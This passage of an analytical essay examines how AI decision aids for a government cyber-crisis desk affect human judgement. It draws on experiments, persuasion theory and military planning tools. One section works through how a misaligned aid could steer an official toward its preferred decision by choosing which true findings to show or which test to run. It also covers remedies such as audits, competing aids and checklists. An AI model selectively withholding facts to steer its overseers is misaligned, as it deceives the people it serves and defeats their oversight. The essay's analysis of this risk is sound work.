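| Evidence for and against, always visible | 0.185 |
| None | 0.200 |
| Recommended probability and evidence | 0.201 |
| Evidence for and against, behind buttons | 0.230 |

The last row shows the version closest to Miller's proposal, because participants decided when to look at the evidence. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the result is not encouraging, because the evaluative AI group had the worst average, close to the 0.25 that anyone could get by answering 50% every time.

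Kornowicz's experiment could have missed a modest benefit or harm. Each person made only four estimates, and the sample was only large enough to reliably detect a medium-sized effect. Participants also had only two possible answers to explore, whereas Miller's doctor had seven hypotheses.

Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative AI group opened the evidence in every round. When participants described how they had made their estimates, people in that group mentioned an average of about 1.6 of the strangers' characteristics, compared with about three for people who worked alone. The groups that saw a recommendation also mentioned fewer than people who worked alone. People still let the AI do part of their thinking even when it did not give them an answer.

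The case for showing people evidence instead of a recommendation is therefore strongest when the AI is often wrong. Support for showing evidence rather than giving no help comes more from DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, where quotations without a verdict raised accuracy, but only until people had practised the task.

### How much evidence is enough

Accuracy can also stay the same while the official's evidence threshold moves. Suppose she reviews 100 real attacks and 100 false alarms. Her sensitivity, or ability to tell them apart, stays at 1.5, but her threshold falls by 0.34:

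| Evidence threshold | Real attacks missed | False alarms accepted | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.17 | 28 | 18 | 46 |
| −0.17 | 18 | 28 | 46 |

She is right 77% of the time in both rows, so a test that measured only her accuracy would show no change. But with the lower threshold, she catches ten more attacks and blames someone for ten more attacks that never happened.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found a fall of 0.34 when people received an AI recommendation with an explanation. Their 290 participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words, taken from puzzles full of misleading clues. The AI's answers came from GPT-4, and the researchers arranged for them to be right 70% of the time. Each person completed ten training rounds with feedback and ten test rounds without it.

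One group worked alone. The table compares the other four with it.

| Help | Change in evidence threshold |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Evidence and uncertainty, without a recommendation | −0.09 (could be chance) |

Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the five groups, but all three kinds of recommendation made people more inclined to say that the theme was present. Neither the explanation nor the tools for exploring alternatives prevented this, which is discouraging for designers who hope to keep the recommendation and add safeguards.

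The effect also grew with use in two groups, those who saw a recommendation by itself and those who saw one with an explanation. Both lowered their thresholds between training and testing, while people who worked alone or had only evidence did not. All five groups became more sensitive, and the group with only evidence improved the most.

The finding that evidence alone does not move the threshold is less certain than the finding about recommendations. The estimate of −0.09 has a margin of error of about 0.12, so the true effect could range from a slight rise to a fall of 0.21, as large as the effect of a plain recommendation. A larger experiment is needed to settle this.

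A lower threshold isn't always worse, either. Unaided participants were very reluctant to say yes, with a threshold of about 1.16, so the recommendations moved people closer to zero, where they would lean neither way. Someone who considered a missed theme and a false one equally bad might welcome that. But the stakes were the same in every group, and only the design of the help differed. If a similar shift happened on the crisis desk, the screen's designer would have changed how much proof the government requires before it retaliates.

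Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but not a different threshold. But their participants were members of the public, so the result is a good reason to test crisis officials but weak evidence of how those officials would respond.

### Flagging the moment

An aid can help without showing any evidence. *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, compared two kinds of signal in a chess experiment. An attention signal only marked a moment as critical, while an action signal revealed the best move. About 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles, played full games with one kind of signal or with no help.

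Both signals were better than none, and for expert players, attention signals gave over 70% of the benefit of action signals. Poulidis and colleagues call the weaker play that followed action signals the "uncharted waters" effect. Players made more mistakes and took longer over their moves, which the researchers attribute to reduced effort and a broken train of thought. One player admitted to becoming lazy and trusting the signals without calculating.

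*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues) suggests another reason why the best move can backfire. A strong chess program chooses a move assuming that equally good moves will follow. A person who can't find those moves may do worse than after a simpler choice. The explanations are compatible, but they call for different remedies. Encouraging the player to think harder may help with lost concentration, but not with a position beyond their ability.

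The same could happen on the crisis desk. Isolating the northern section might be the best response only if engineers then reconnect the hospitals in the right order. An official would probably know this if she had worked out the plan herself, but might not if she had merely accepted the recommendation to "isolate the northern section".

Critical moments are unusually easy to flag in chess, because everything is on the board and the program is strong enough to recognise them reliably. The player learns from the flag that hard thinking is worthwhile now. An aid on the crisis desk would have to pick out such moments without knowing the right response, and the message "this decision is important" would add little on a night when every decision is important. "A maintenance contractor had remote access to the same substations tonight" is more useful because it gives the official something her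 staff can investigate.

### Asking questions

Neither a flag nor a list of evidence helps the official decide what she cares about. Miller accepts that evaluative AI doesn't help people work out the values of those a decision affects. Philosophers who study moral enhancement, the project of making people better at moral judgement, have worked on this problem.

Some proposed AI advisers would learn a person's values and then recommend the action that fits them best. *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) instead proposes an assistant that questions users, as Socrates did, and leaves them to reach a judgement through dialogue. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) argues that AI could be more effective than human moral teaching only if it aimed to make people better at deciding reflectively for themselves, rather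 than to influence their behaviour directly.

Such an assistant might be most useful to the crisis desk before a crisis. Suppose the official has written down that she considers one major escalation as bad as 100 million homes losing power. The assistant could ask whether the figure would be the same if the power cut lasted a week in winter, or whether she had counted the people who would die in each case. Whether or not she changed the figure, she would better understand why she chose it.

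The Socratic assistant is still mostly a proposal. In a Nautilus interview, a researcher said that nobody had developed it commercially, although some companies had contacted Lara about it. Anyone who builds one should measure evidence thresholds, as Benk and Miller did, because an assistant that keeps asking "Are you sure?" could raise the official's threshold without giving her any new reason for doubt.

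### Effort, neglect and inexperience

Aids that surface considerations leave more of the mental work to people, who tend to avoid it. Miller cites experiments that Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos published in 2021 on designs that make people think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by asking for their own decision first. These designs slightly reduced over-reliance, but participants liked them least. Miller expects people who use evaluative AI to choose less effort and accept worse results. Kornowicz found no significant difference in how demanding participants found the task, but each made only four estimates, so the result might not hold for an official investigating her twentieth alarm of the night.

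Miller therefore recommends evaluative AI for decisions that are rare, have medium or high stakes and leave time to explore, and thinks Bluster can be useful when time is short. The crisis desk's decision is rare and serious, but the official has only an hour. In two of the three experiments on evaluative AI, people also took longer to use evidence that came without a recommendation.

Another drawback is under-reliance. An official who receives evidence instead of an answer can more easily ignore what the AI gets right, as the house-price experiment showed. Le and colleagues also found that the people who most often disagreed with the AI when it was right had seen the evidence for one price without knowing which price it supported. Many gave up on the evidence and went back to the facts about the house. Deleting the recommendation from an existing system's output is therefore a poor way to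 build a narrow-scope aid, because the official needs to see which hypotheses the evidence is about.

Giving people more information doesn't always correct under-reliance. The researcher interviewed by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy found that people generally gave the AI's assessments too little weight. But when the AI was uncertain, people who saw its assessment were less accurate than people without AI help. An aid that shows the official every weak clue could make her decisions worse, even if it describes each clue accurately.

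Novices also benefit less from this kind of help. The weaker chess players gained less from attention signals than the experts, and Poulidis and colleagues conclude that less experienced people often need more explicit support. A flag shows novices where to look, but they may not recognise what is there. Evaluative AI has a similar limitation, because someone who knows little about power grids will propose fewer good explanations for the intrusion.

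Giving novices recommendations until they become experts won't work if the recommendations keep them from learning. Evidence may teach them more. In 2022, Gajos and Mamykina found that people who saw an AI's explanation without its recommendation made better decisions and learned more. The crisis desk could have new staff practise with evidence alone, in exercises where mistakes do no harm and someone tells them afterwards what they missed.

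## How an aid that gives no advice can still steer the decision

The aids that check, compute and raise considerations all have to leave things out. The logs run to 40,000 lines, and the official has time to read perhaps a page about them. Whoever chooses what goes on that page has some power over her decision, even if every word is true. Economists have worked out the limits of this power when the reader reasons perfectly.

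### A prosecutor and a rational judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) begins with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants only correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge thinks a wrongful conviction is as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. Without any evidence, she acquits everyone.

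The prosecutor chooses the investigation, for example which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call. The law requires him to report the full outcome, so he can't lie or hide results. The judge knows what he chose and why.

After a perfect investigation, the judge would convict only the guilty, who are 30 of every 100 defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A flagged defendant is then 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so the judge convicts all 60.

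| Investigation | Convictions | Guilty people freed | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's test | 60 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| A perfect test | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The judge is right 70% of the time, the same as if she acquitted everyone without looking at the evidence. The test has only replaced wrongful acquittals with wrongful convictions. Yet she reasons correctly, and she knows that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions. She convicts because a flag raises the probability of guilt to 50%, and ignoring it wouldn't improve her record.

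Correct reasoning puts only one limit on the prosecutor. The judge's beliefs after the test must average out to the belief she started with, as they do here: (40% × 0) + (60% × 50%) = 30%. To get the most convictions, he makes sure that the people she acquits are certainly innocent and that those she convicts are exactly at her evidence threshold. If guilt starts out less likely than the threshold requires, this gives:

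largest share of convictions = starting probability of guilt ÷ evidence threshold

If the judge convicts at a 50% probability of guilt, 60% of defendants are convicted. If she required 90%, the figure would be 33%, barely more than the share who are guilty. A high threshold therefore protects her well against someone who wants her to act, but not at all against someone who wants her not to act, because that person can succeed by making sure the investigation finds nothing useful.

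### What a ban on recommendations removes

The two results of the prosecutor's test could just as well read "convict" and "acquit". Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that the "sender", the party who supplies the information, can replace any scheme for supplying it with one that only names an action. They show that a rational person will follow the named action and that the new scheme serves the sender equally well.

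Suppose an investigation can end in 100 different findings, some of which lead the judge to convict and the rest to acquit. Now suppose that, instead of the finding, the judge sees only the word "convict" or "acquit", matching the verdict the finding would have led to. The findings replaced by "convict" each made guilt at least 50% likely, so guilt is also at least 50% likely on average across them. A judge who sees only that word still has good reason to convict, and every defendant gets the same verdict as before.

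A problem for the narrow-scope proposal is that an aid with its own aims could use its choice of what to investigate to bring about the decisions it would have recommended, even if a government forbade it to recommend anything.

A ban on recommendations still has some value, because the proof covers only recommendations that a rational person would follow after allowing for the sender's aims. Real people also follow recommendations they should reject, as pilots did with faulty command displays, and a ban removes that extra influence. The sender also has to know how much evidence the other person requires. Suppose one finding makes guilt 55% likely and another makes it 95% likely. A judge who convicts at 50% loses nothing if both are reported as "convict", but a judge who requires 90% needs to tell them apart. An aid that reports probabilities can serve officials with different values, while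 a bare "convict" has one threshold built in.

The theory also assumes that the sender has aims of its own, chooses the test before knowing the result, and is committed to reporting that result truthfully, which may not hold for an AI aid. Kamenica and Gentzkow think such commitment is realistic in some settings. US prosecutors, for example, must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers must register a trial before they enrol patients. An AI system with a fixed configuration resembles a committed sender because it tends to treat similar cases alike. But the theory's judge knows exactly how the prosecutor's test works, and an official will rarely know that much about her aid.

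Other work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who doesn't know what share of defendants are guilty, and *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers official reports that a leader may have secretly influenced. If the receiver is rational, the sender can't gain more from any other form of communication than from the committed version. This limit doesn't apply to officials who reason imperfectly.

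### Facts in bulk

The largest experiment on how AI changes people's minds suggests that AI persuades most effectively by providing information. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers told the AI which side to argue and randomly assigned it one of eight approaches, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or supplying facts and evidence.

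Supplying facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Across all the AI versions tested, the number of checkable claims per conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims probably did not add to its persuasiveness, because telling another model to invent information made that model less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. Checking each claim would therefore protect the official from false statements, but might do little to reduce the effect of many true ones.

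*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an AI can still influence people when it is supposed to tell the truth. The American participants each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and about nine in ten of these theories were false. Belief in the theory rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when GPT-4o argued for it without restriction, and by 4.6 points when the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments.

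That is a large reduction, though some of it came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory. About 6% of its relevant claims were still false, so the remaining effect didn't come only from true statements. But belief also rose by 5.1 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, probably because true statements can create a false impression when they are chosen to support one side and stripped of context.

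An aid told only to inform may also influence people about as much as one told to persuade. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), an AI presented evidence against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Belief fell by 10.9 points when the AI was told to persuade and by 11.6 points when it was told to inform, though the experiment could have detected only a large difference between the two. This influence was probably good for people, since it moved them away from poorly supported beliefs, but it would be harmful if the facts were badly chosen.

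Crisis officials have more at stake than members of the public who chat about politics or conspiracies, and usually more expertise, but expertise may not help much if information arrives faster than anyone can examine it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. Limited to replies of about 50 words at roughly the speed of human writing, the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A word limit might also reduce the pressure on an official, but the aid would have to leave out even more information.

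### First on the list

An aid also has to put its findings in some order. Every Monday, the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation, emails a list of new papers to more than 23,000 subscribers. In 2013 and 2014, the list averaged about 20 papers, and their order depended on when staff finished processing them and was effectively random. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) found that the paper at the top still received 33% more views, about 30% more downloads and 27% more citations.

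Many of these readers were experts, and a paper's position did not indicate its quality. Feenberg and colleagues think the best explanation is that busy people skim. They found some evidence that the advantage was greater on longer lists and smaller in summer, when subscribers may have more time. A crisis desk is busier than an economics department, so if an aid lists the contractor's remote access seventh out of twelve considerations, the official may never get to it. She would probably read all of a list of four or five.

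Even then, the order in which people see information can matter. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people customer reviews of a product and an AI summary of reviews. The summary influenced people who saw it before the reviews more than those who saw it afterwards. Participants said the reviews were more helpful, and often underestimated how much the summary had affected them. So an official's own account of what influenced her is weak evidence. A better test is to give similar officials the same findings in different orders and compare their decisions.

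### Six true findings

Suppose the official thinks there is a 30% chance that the rival is behind the intrusion, and will send the rival a formal warning if that estimate reaches 50%. The aid has six findings, all true and independent of each other. Three are twice as likely if the rival is responsible, and three are half as likely. They cancel out, so an official who saw all six would stay at 30%.

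If the aid shows her only the three that point to the rival, then:

new odds = 3/7 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24/7

That is a probability of 77%, and she sends the warning. If she sees only the other three, her estimate falls to 5%. The aid can produce either result without making a false statement or a recommendation.

This works only because she treats the three findings as if they were all the aid had found. The prosecutor's method would also work on an official who doesn't make that mistake. Suppose the aid has time for one investigation, and compares the intruders' software with the rival's known tools. The software always matches if the rival is responsible, and matches 3 times in 7 if someone else is, because other groups have copied the tools. The aid reports the result in full. It could instead have traced the contractor's stolen password, which would have settled the question. Over 100 such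 nights, the official sees a match and warns the rival 60 times, although the rival is responsible only 30 times.

### An aim or a blind spot

A misaligned aid and an honest aid that selects facts poorly might show the official the same misleading page. Training has left the misaligned aid with a preference about what she decides, and its omissions serve that preference. The honest aid has no such preference, but it might favour facts that are easy to retrieve or that resemble the cases in its training data.

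AI systems can favour some options for no apparent reason. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), AI shopping agents chose the first product they saw in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% of trials where they had little other information to guide the choice. Summaries can also mislead. Wang and colleagues cite research in which AI summaries of online discussions made polarised threads look balanced. If nine of the desk's analysts blamed the rival and one blamed a criminal gang, a summary with a sentence on each view could make the desk seem evenly divided.

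An honest but flawed aid and a misaligned one could do equal harm on any one night. Over many nights, the honest aid's omissions would probably depend on its flaw and not on what is at stake, and engineers can look for that flaw and correct it. The misaligned aid's omissions would probably favour the decision it prefers. Training a system to have no goals, as LawZero hopes to do, addresses that bias but doesn't ensure that the system selects information well.

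A rival can also exploit a flaw in an aid that was not designed to mislead. If the rival learns that the aid gives too much weight to shared code, it can plant code that points to another country. The rival then takes the role of the prosecutor, and the aid passes on the planted evidence.

### Remedies and their limits

An official could count omissions against the aid's case. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed senders who must tell the truth but can leave things out. Hiding things stops working if the reader can verify what the sender reports and assumes that anything missing is unfavourable to the sender's case. Suppose the official knows that the aid always has six findings and favours a warning. When it shows her three that point to the rival, she assumes that the other three point away, and her estimate returns to 30%. She would count a fourth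 finding that pointed to the rival only if the aid showed it to her.

To do this, she needs to know a lot, including how many findings there are and which way the aid is biased. If an honest aid had found only the three it showed her, the right estimate would be 77%, and her suspicion would make her estimate wrong. She also can't work out the result of a test that nobody ran by being sceptical. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that letting the prosecutor hide results doesn't change the outcomes, and the judge still convicts 60% of defendants, provided that she knows which test he ordered and can verify what he does report.

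A warning doesn't necessarily make people sceptical either. In one version of the *Just the Facts* experiment, Costello and colleagues told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Their belief still fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 points without a warning, and the difference could be due to chance.

Competition between senders can bring out more information. Gentzkow and Kamenica showed in later work that, under certain conditions, more competition can't reduce what the receiver learns. Suppose a defence lawyer wants acquittals and can order any test the prosecutor can. The 60 flagged defendants are exactly at the judge's threshold, so the defence gains from any further test that puts some of them slightly below it. The prosecutor then gains from testing those people again. Neither side can safely stop testing until the judge knows who is guilty.

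For the crisis desk, this would mean two aids that argue opposite sides and have equal access to the evidence. But two aids built on the same AI model may overlook the same things, and a good forgery could deceive both. The official also has to use the argument in the time available, and in DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, a pair of opposing fact-checks brought no clear benefit. Correction has worked better. In their experiments without the accuracy instruction, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation then corrected its false claims. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell below its starting level. But that second AI had specific false statements to correct, while an aid that corrects omissions must first find out what is missing.

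The official can also choose the test herself by setting the questions. If the judge could order the investigation, she would pick the perfect test and the prosecutor's advantage would disappear. Asking "Who else had access to the substations tonight?" would bring up the contractor, even if the aid would otherwise have left the contractor out. But the official has to think of the question, and she may ask a bad one. Even a perfectly honest aid will give a one-sided answer to "What evidence points to the rival?"

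A fixed checklist makes sure someone asks the important questions every time. Academic departments already follow set rules about what information to collect before they grant tenure. A government could require its aid to report on the same points in every crisis, such as who had access, which logs have valid signatures, what the best evidence against the leading explanation is, and which checks there was no time to run. But people write checklists with past crises in mind, and a rival that obtains the list can prepare for it. Each extra item also takes up part of the hour.

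The aid could list any remaining findings in random order, so that the same kind of fact doesn't always come first. The National Bureau of Economic Research has done this with its list of papers since September 2015, and now shuffles the list separately for each email. Shuffling is fair to economists who compete for readers over many weeks, but it is less suitable for a single emergency, where it might put the most important fact last.

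Finally, auditors can examine what the aid left out. Suppose that over a year of exercises, an aid found 400 facts that pointed to the rival and 400 that pointed away, but showed officials 240 of the first kind and only 80 of the second. The gap needs an explanation, although the facts that pointed away may have been less important. To find out, auditors could repeat some exercises with the missing facts restored and count how many officials changed their decision.

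Audits of real crises come too late to change the decision, and auditors have to recognise a misleading selection of true facts. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), persuaders made misleading statements without any false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations, but the low count may partly reflect how hard misleading statements are to identify. The persuaders were also free to make false statements, which are easier to catch, so an aid restricted to true ones might leave auditors fewer obvious signs of steering.

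The aid's records also can't show what it would have found if it had looked elsewhere. To find that out, a separate team would have to investigate a sample of past cases from the raw logs, without seeing the aid's output. Each set of logs would take 90 minutes of the analysts' time, so a government could do this for a few cases a month, but not during the crisis.

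## Whether narrow aids are fast enough

The crisis desk has only an hour, and reading evidence, comparing forecasts and asking further questions all use some of it. Whether a narrow aid leaves enough time depends on how the desk spends the hour and which tasks the aid shortens.

### Where the hour goes

Suppose that without AI the desk takes 40 minutes to gather and analyse information, 12 to deliberate and 8 to get the response authorised. In that time the analysts can only sample the logs. The response goes out after an hour, which is all the time the desk has.

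Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, shows how much a whole process gains when one part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ s]

Here p is the share of the original time that the improved part took, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Gathering and analysis take 40 of the 60 minutes, so p is 2/3. If an aid does this work 100 times faster:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.3333 + 0.0067) = 2.94

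The cycle falls from 60 minutes to 20.4. Even an instant aid could not get it below 20, because people would still need 20 minutes to deliberate and authorise.

An aid that also recommends a response can shorten the deliberation. If the official needs only 4 minutes to consider the recommendation, the totals in minutes are:

| Help | Gathering and analysis | Deliberation | Authorisation | Total |
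|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 12 | 8 | 60 |
| Faster analysis | 0.4 | 12 | 8 | 20.4 |
| Faster analysis and a recommendation | 0.4 | 4 | 8 | 12.4 |
| A check of the finished decision | 40 | 12 | 8 | 60, plus the check |

With faster analysis alone, the desk finishes almost 40 minutes early. The official could use that time to question the forecasts or have analysts inspect the log entries that matter most. The recommendation gets the response out 8 minutes sooner, but it does so by taking away time she would have spent weighing the options herself.

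The desk needs the 8 minutes that a recommendation saves only if its deadline falls between 12.4 and 20.4 minutes. It can meet a longer deadline without a recommendation. If the deadline is shorter, the desk is late even with a recommendation, and the government also has to shorten the authorisation.

An aid that only checks the finished decision doesn't make the process faster. If it finds a serious error in the 60th minute, nobody has time to correct it. The government could save time by letting the aid's approval replace part of the human review, but that would hand part of the authorisation to the aid. An aid that checks the original report helps more with speed, because it does work that analysts would otherwise do in the first 40 minutes.

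The rival can also shorten the deadline, because faster intruders will reach the control system sooner.

### Where machines save the most time

The desk's figures are invented, but military staff do seem to spend much of their time collecting information. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes an interview with Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that brought AI into military intelligence. Cukor recalled that before such technology, people spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software had collected the data instantly, the same work would have taken 3% as long. These figures are a rough recollection by someone who built the alternative, and they don't include the time commanders took to decide.

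A US Air Force tool shows that an aid can achieve a lot just by informing people. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports Senate testimony about it by Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command. During the 2026 war with Iran, the tool sent aircrews and drone operators intelligence about threats in two to three seconds. People would have needed 20 to 30 minutes, by which time a warning about a missile battery could be useless.

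Conley told senators that data showed the tool had saved many aircraft, but gave no figures. The crews still chose how to respond, but the tool also converted top-secret material to a lower classification so that they could receive it. People now supervised that process instead of handling it throughout. The aid was therefore narrow for the pilots, although it had taken over part of the work of releasing secrets.

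### How long people take

In Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, people took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision when they had evidence without a recommendation, about two-thirds longer than the 28.9 seconds they took with only a recommendation.

If the same ratio held on the crisis desk, a recommendation would cut the 12 minutes of deliberation to about 7, not 4, and the whole cycle would take about 15.6 minutes. For one grave decision, the extra time is short enough to accept so that the official does the weighing. Extra time matters more for routine alarms, because 20 seconds on each of 100 alarms adds up to 33 minutes.

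Checking can take very little extra time if it happens while people work. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, which reviews clinicians' records, Agweyu and colleagues found a median consultation time of 11 minutes both with and without the tool. Their unplanned analysis suggests that consultations may have run slightly longer with it, by about a minute at most. The tool worked in stages, so nobody had to wait for one large check at the end. Clinicians also set aside much of its advice, which may have saved time but reduced the benefit.

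Eisemann and colleagues report that radiologists in PRAIM, the German breast-screening study, spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations the AI had tagged as normal, 30 seconds on unclassified ones and 99 seconds on safety-net cases. These figures don't prove that the tags saved time, because easy images are quicker to read anyway, and the researchers could not measure reading times in the group without AI.

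The 99 seconds may also partly reflect harder images. Even if the alert caused all of the extra 69 seconds, it appeared in fewer than one examination in 100, so it would have added less than a second per examination on average, a delay a clinic can easily accommodate. The crisis desk can't average a delay over thousands of cases, so its staff need to know how long each objection takes to resolve.

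### When only seconds remain

In a few jobs, designers have concluded that people don't have time to work out the answer. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS II, that tracks nearby aircraft and estimates when each will be closest. It first gives a traffic advisory, usually 20 to 48 seconds before that point, depending on altitude. The advisory alerts the crew to the other aircraft and helps them look for it, but contains no instruction.

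If the danger grows, the system issues a resolution advisory, which is a command to make a vertical manoeuvre such as a climb, about 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. The design assumes that pilots will start to respond within 5 seconds, or within 2.5 seconds of any later change to the command. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre itself. The system therefore gives the crew information while they have time to prepare, and switches to commands when time is short.

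Besides saving time, commands can be coordinated between aircraft. If both aircraft have the system, their computers command one to climb and the other to descend. Two crews reasoning carefully from the same display might both choose to descend. In 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, an air traffic controller told a Russian airliner to descend while its collision-avoidance system commanded a climb. The crew followed the controller. The airliner collided with a cargo plane that was also descending, as its own system had commanded, and 71 people died. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the system if it conflicts with the controller.

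The case for commands is much weaker in strategic rivalry. In the air, everyone wants to avoid a collision, instruments measure the relevant distances, and regulators approve the rules before any aircraft uses them. A rival wants the official to fail, may falsify her information, and can change its plans once it knows how she will respond. TCAS is good evidence that commands can work in a well-understood emergency with an agreed goal, but a cyberattack may be poorly understood and there may be no agreed goal.

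A few seconds of human involvement may also amount to very little. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The group argues that an operator without a few seconds to think can become a rubber stamp. The rule would exclude time-critical defensive systems, and commanders could waive it.

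That is true, but a pilot also has only 5 seconds to begin obeying a collision-avoidance command. PRAIM's radiologists typically spent three times that long on images the AI had already tagged as normal. An operator with 5 seconds might be able to stop an obvious mistake, such as an attack on a friendly vehicle, but could not check where the intelligence came from. The US Food and Drug Administration has raised a similar concern that clinicians in an emergency may have no time to independently review medical software's advice.

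### Battle plans in seconds

The US Air Force has tested how much time AI can save when people have minutes rather than seconds. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), companies and a military software team build planning tools, and the Air Force compares crews with and without them in simulated battles. The tools propose "courses of action", or plans for using particular forces. A later experiment, MASH, joined several tools.

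| Experiment | People alone | With AI | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Error rates similar to people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 48% of people's plans viable, 97% of the best tool's |
| MASH, May 2026 | 1 task in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 tasks in the same time | Analysis still under way in the published account |

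The size of the gain depends on what one counts. The DASH 2 times in the table come from a general quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). By those figures, AI was 120 times faster in elapsed time and 400 times faster per plan. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said the gain was sixteenfold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

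Speed figures for writing plans also leave out the time needed to check them. General Robert Claude said that some AI plans weren't completely viable and that their mistakes were subtle, such as using the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, one tool's recommendations were valid only 70% of the time, though a single correction would have raised this above 90%.

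If an officer needs a minute to check each plan, generating and checking ten AI plans would take 10 minutes and 8 seconds. People take 16 minutes to write three, so the AI's speed advantage would fall from 120 times to about 1.6 times. The officer could save time by checking only the top-ranked plan, but then the software's ranking would largely determine which plan is chosen.

Ranking is hard to avoid when there are many options. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Nobody can compare 300 plans in a few minutes. The tools ranked them by the commander's intent, which makes their output a recommendation. A narrow-scope aid would have to let the officer filter the plans by her own criteria, such as fuel, risk to civilians and time to arrive.

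The DASH 3 figures in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026) compare the best AI tool with people in general, so they are less clear a victory for AI than they look. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds other qualifications. The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most participants had trained for air operations, not for space or cyber problems, and some forgot details from about 20 pages of briefing documents. The best tool's developers had cleaned and translated the data beforehand. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

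People in a real crisis would also be under stress and might well face an unfamiliar problem, so the result shouldn't be dismissed as unfair. The cleaned data are a more serious objection, since a rival would try to make the data confusing or false.

Writing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's process for producing a plan that forces can carry out. If all 13 took equally long, doing one instantly would make the whole process 1.08 times faster. MASH gives a better idea of the gain from automating several steps together, because it linked tools that identified possible threats, matched forces to them and wrote plans. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, a captain who took part reported completing five or six tasks in the time of one. That is a large improvement, but far smaller than the largest speedups reported for a single step,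 as Amdahl's law would predict.

All these tools recommend, and the published figures don't compare them with aids that only calculate, so they can't show how much of the time saving requires a recommendation. Later experiments may be more informative about the kind of problem the official faces. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund describes a move towards ambiguous situations in which people must weigh trade-offs and no answer is perfect, but that account gives no figures for speed or errors.

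### A target every 86 seconds

The Maven Smart System, software that grew out of Project Maven, has brought this kind of speed to war. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports that US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds on average. That was ten times what had been possible before. Al-Monitor (2026) reports a later pace of 300 to 500 targets a day, or one every three to five minutes.

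Maven both informs and recommends, so it is not a narrow aid. It combines data from many sources on one map, and it can also propose and rank aircraft or other weapons for a strike. The user can then order the strike from the same screen.

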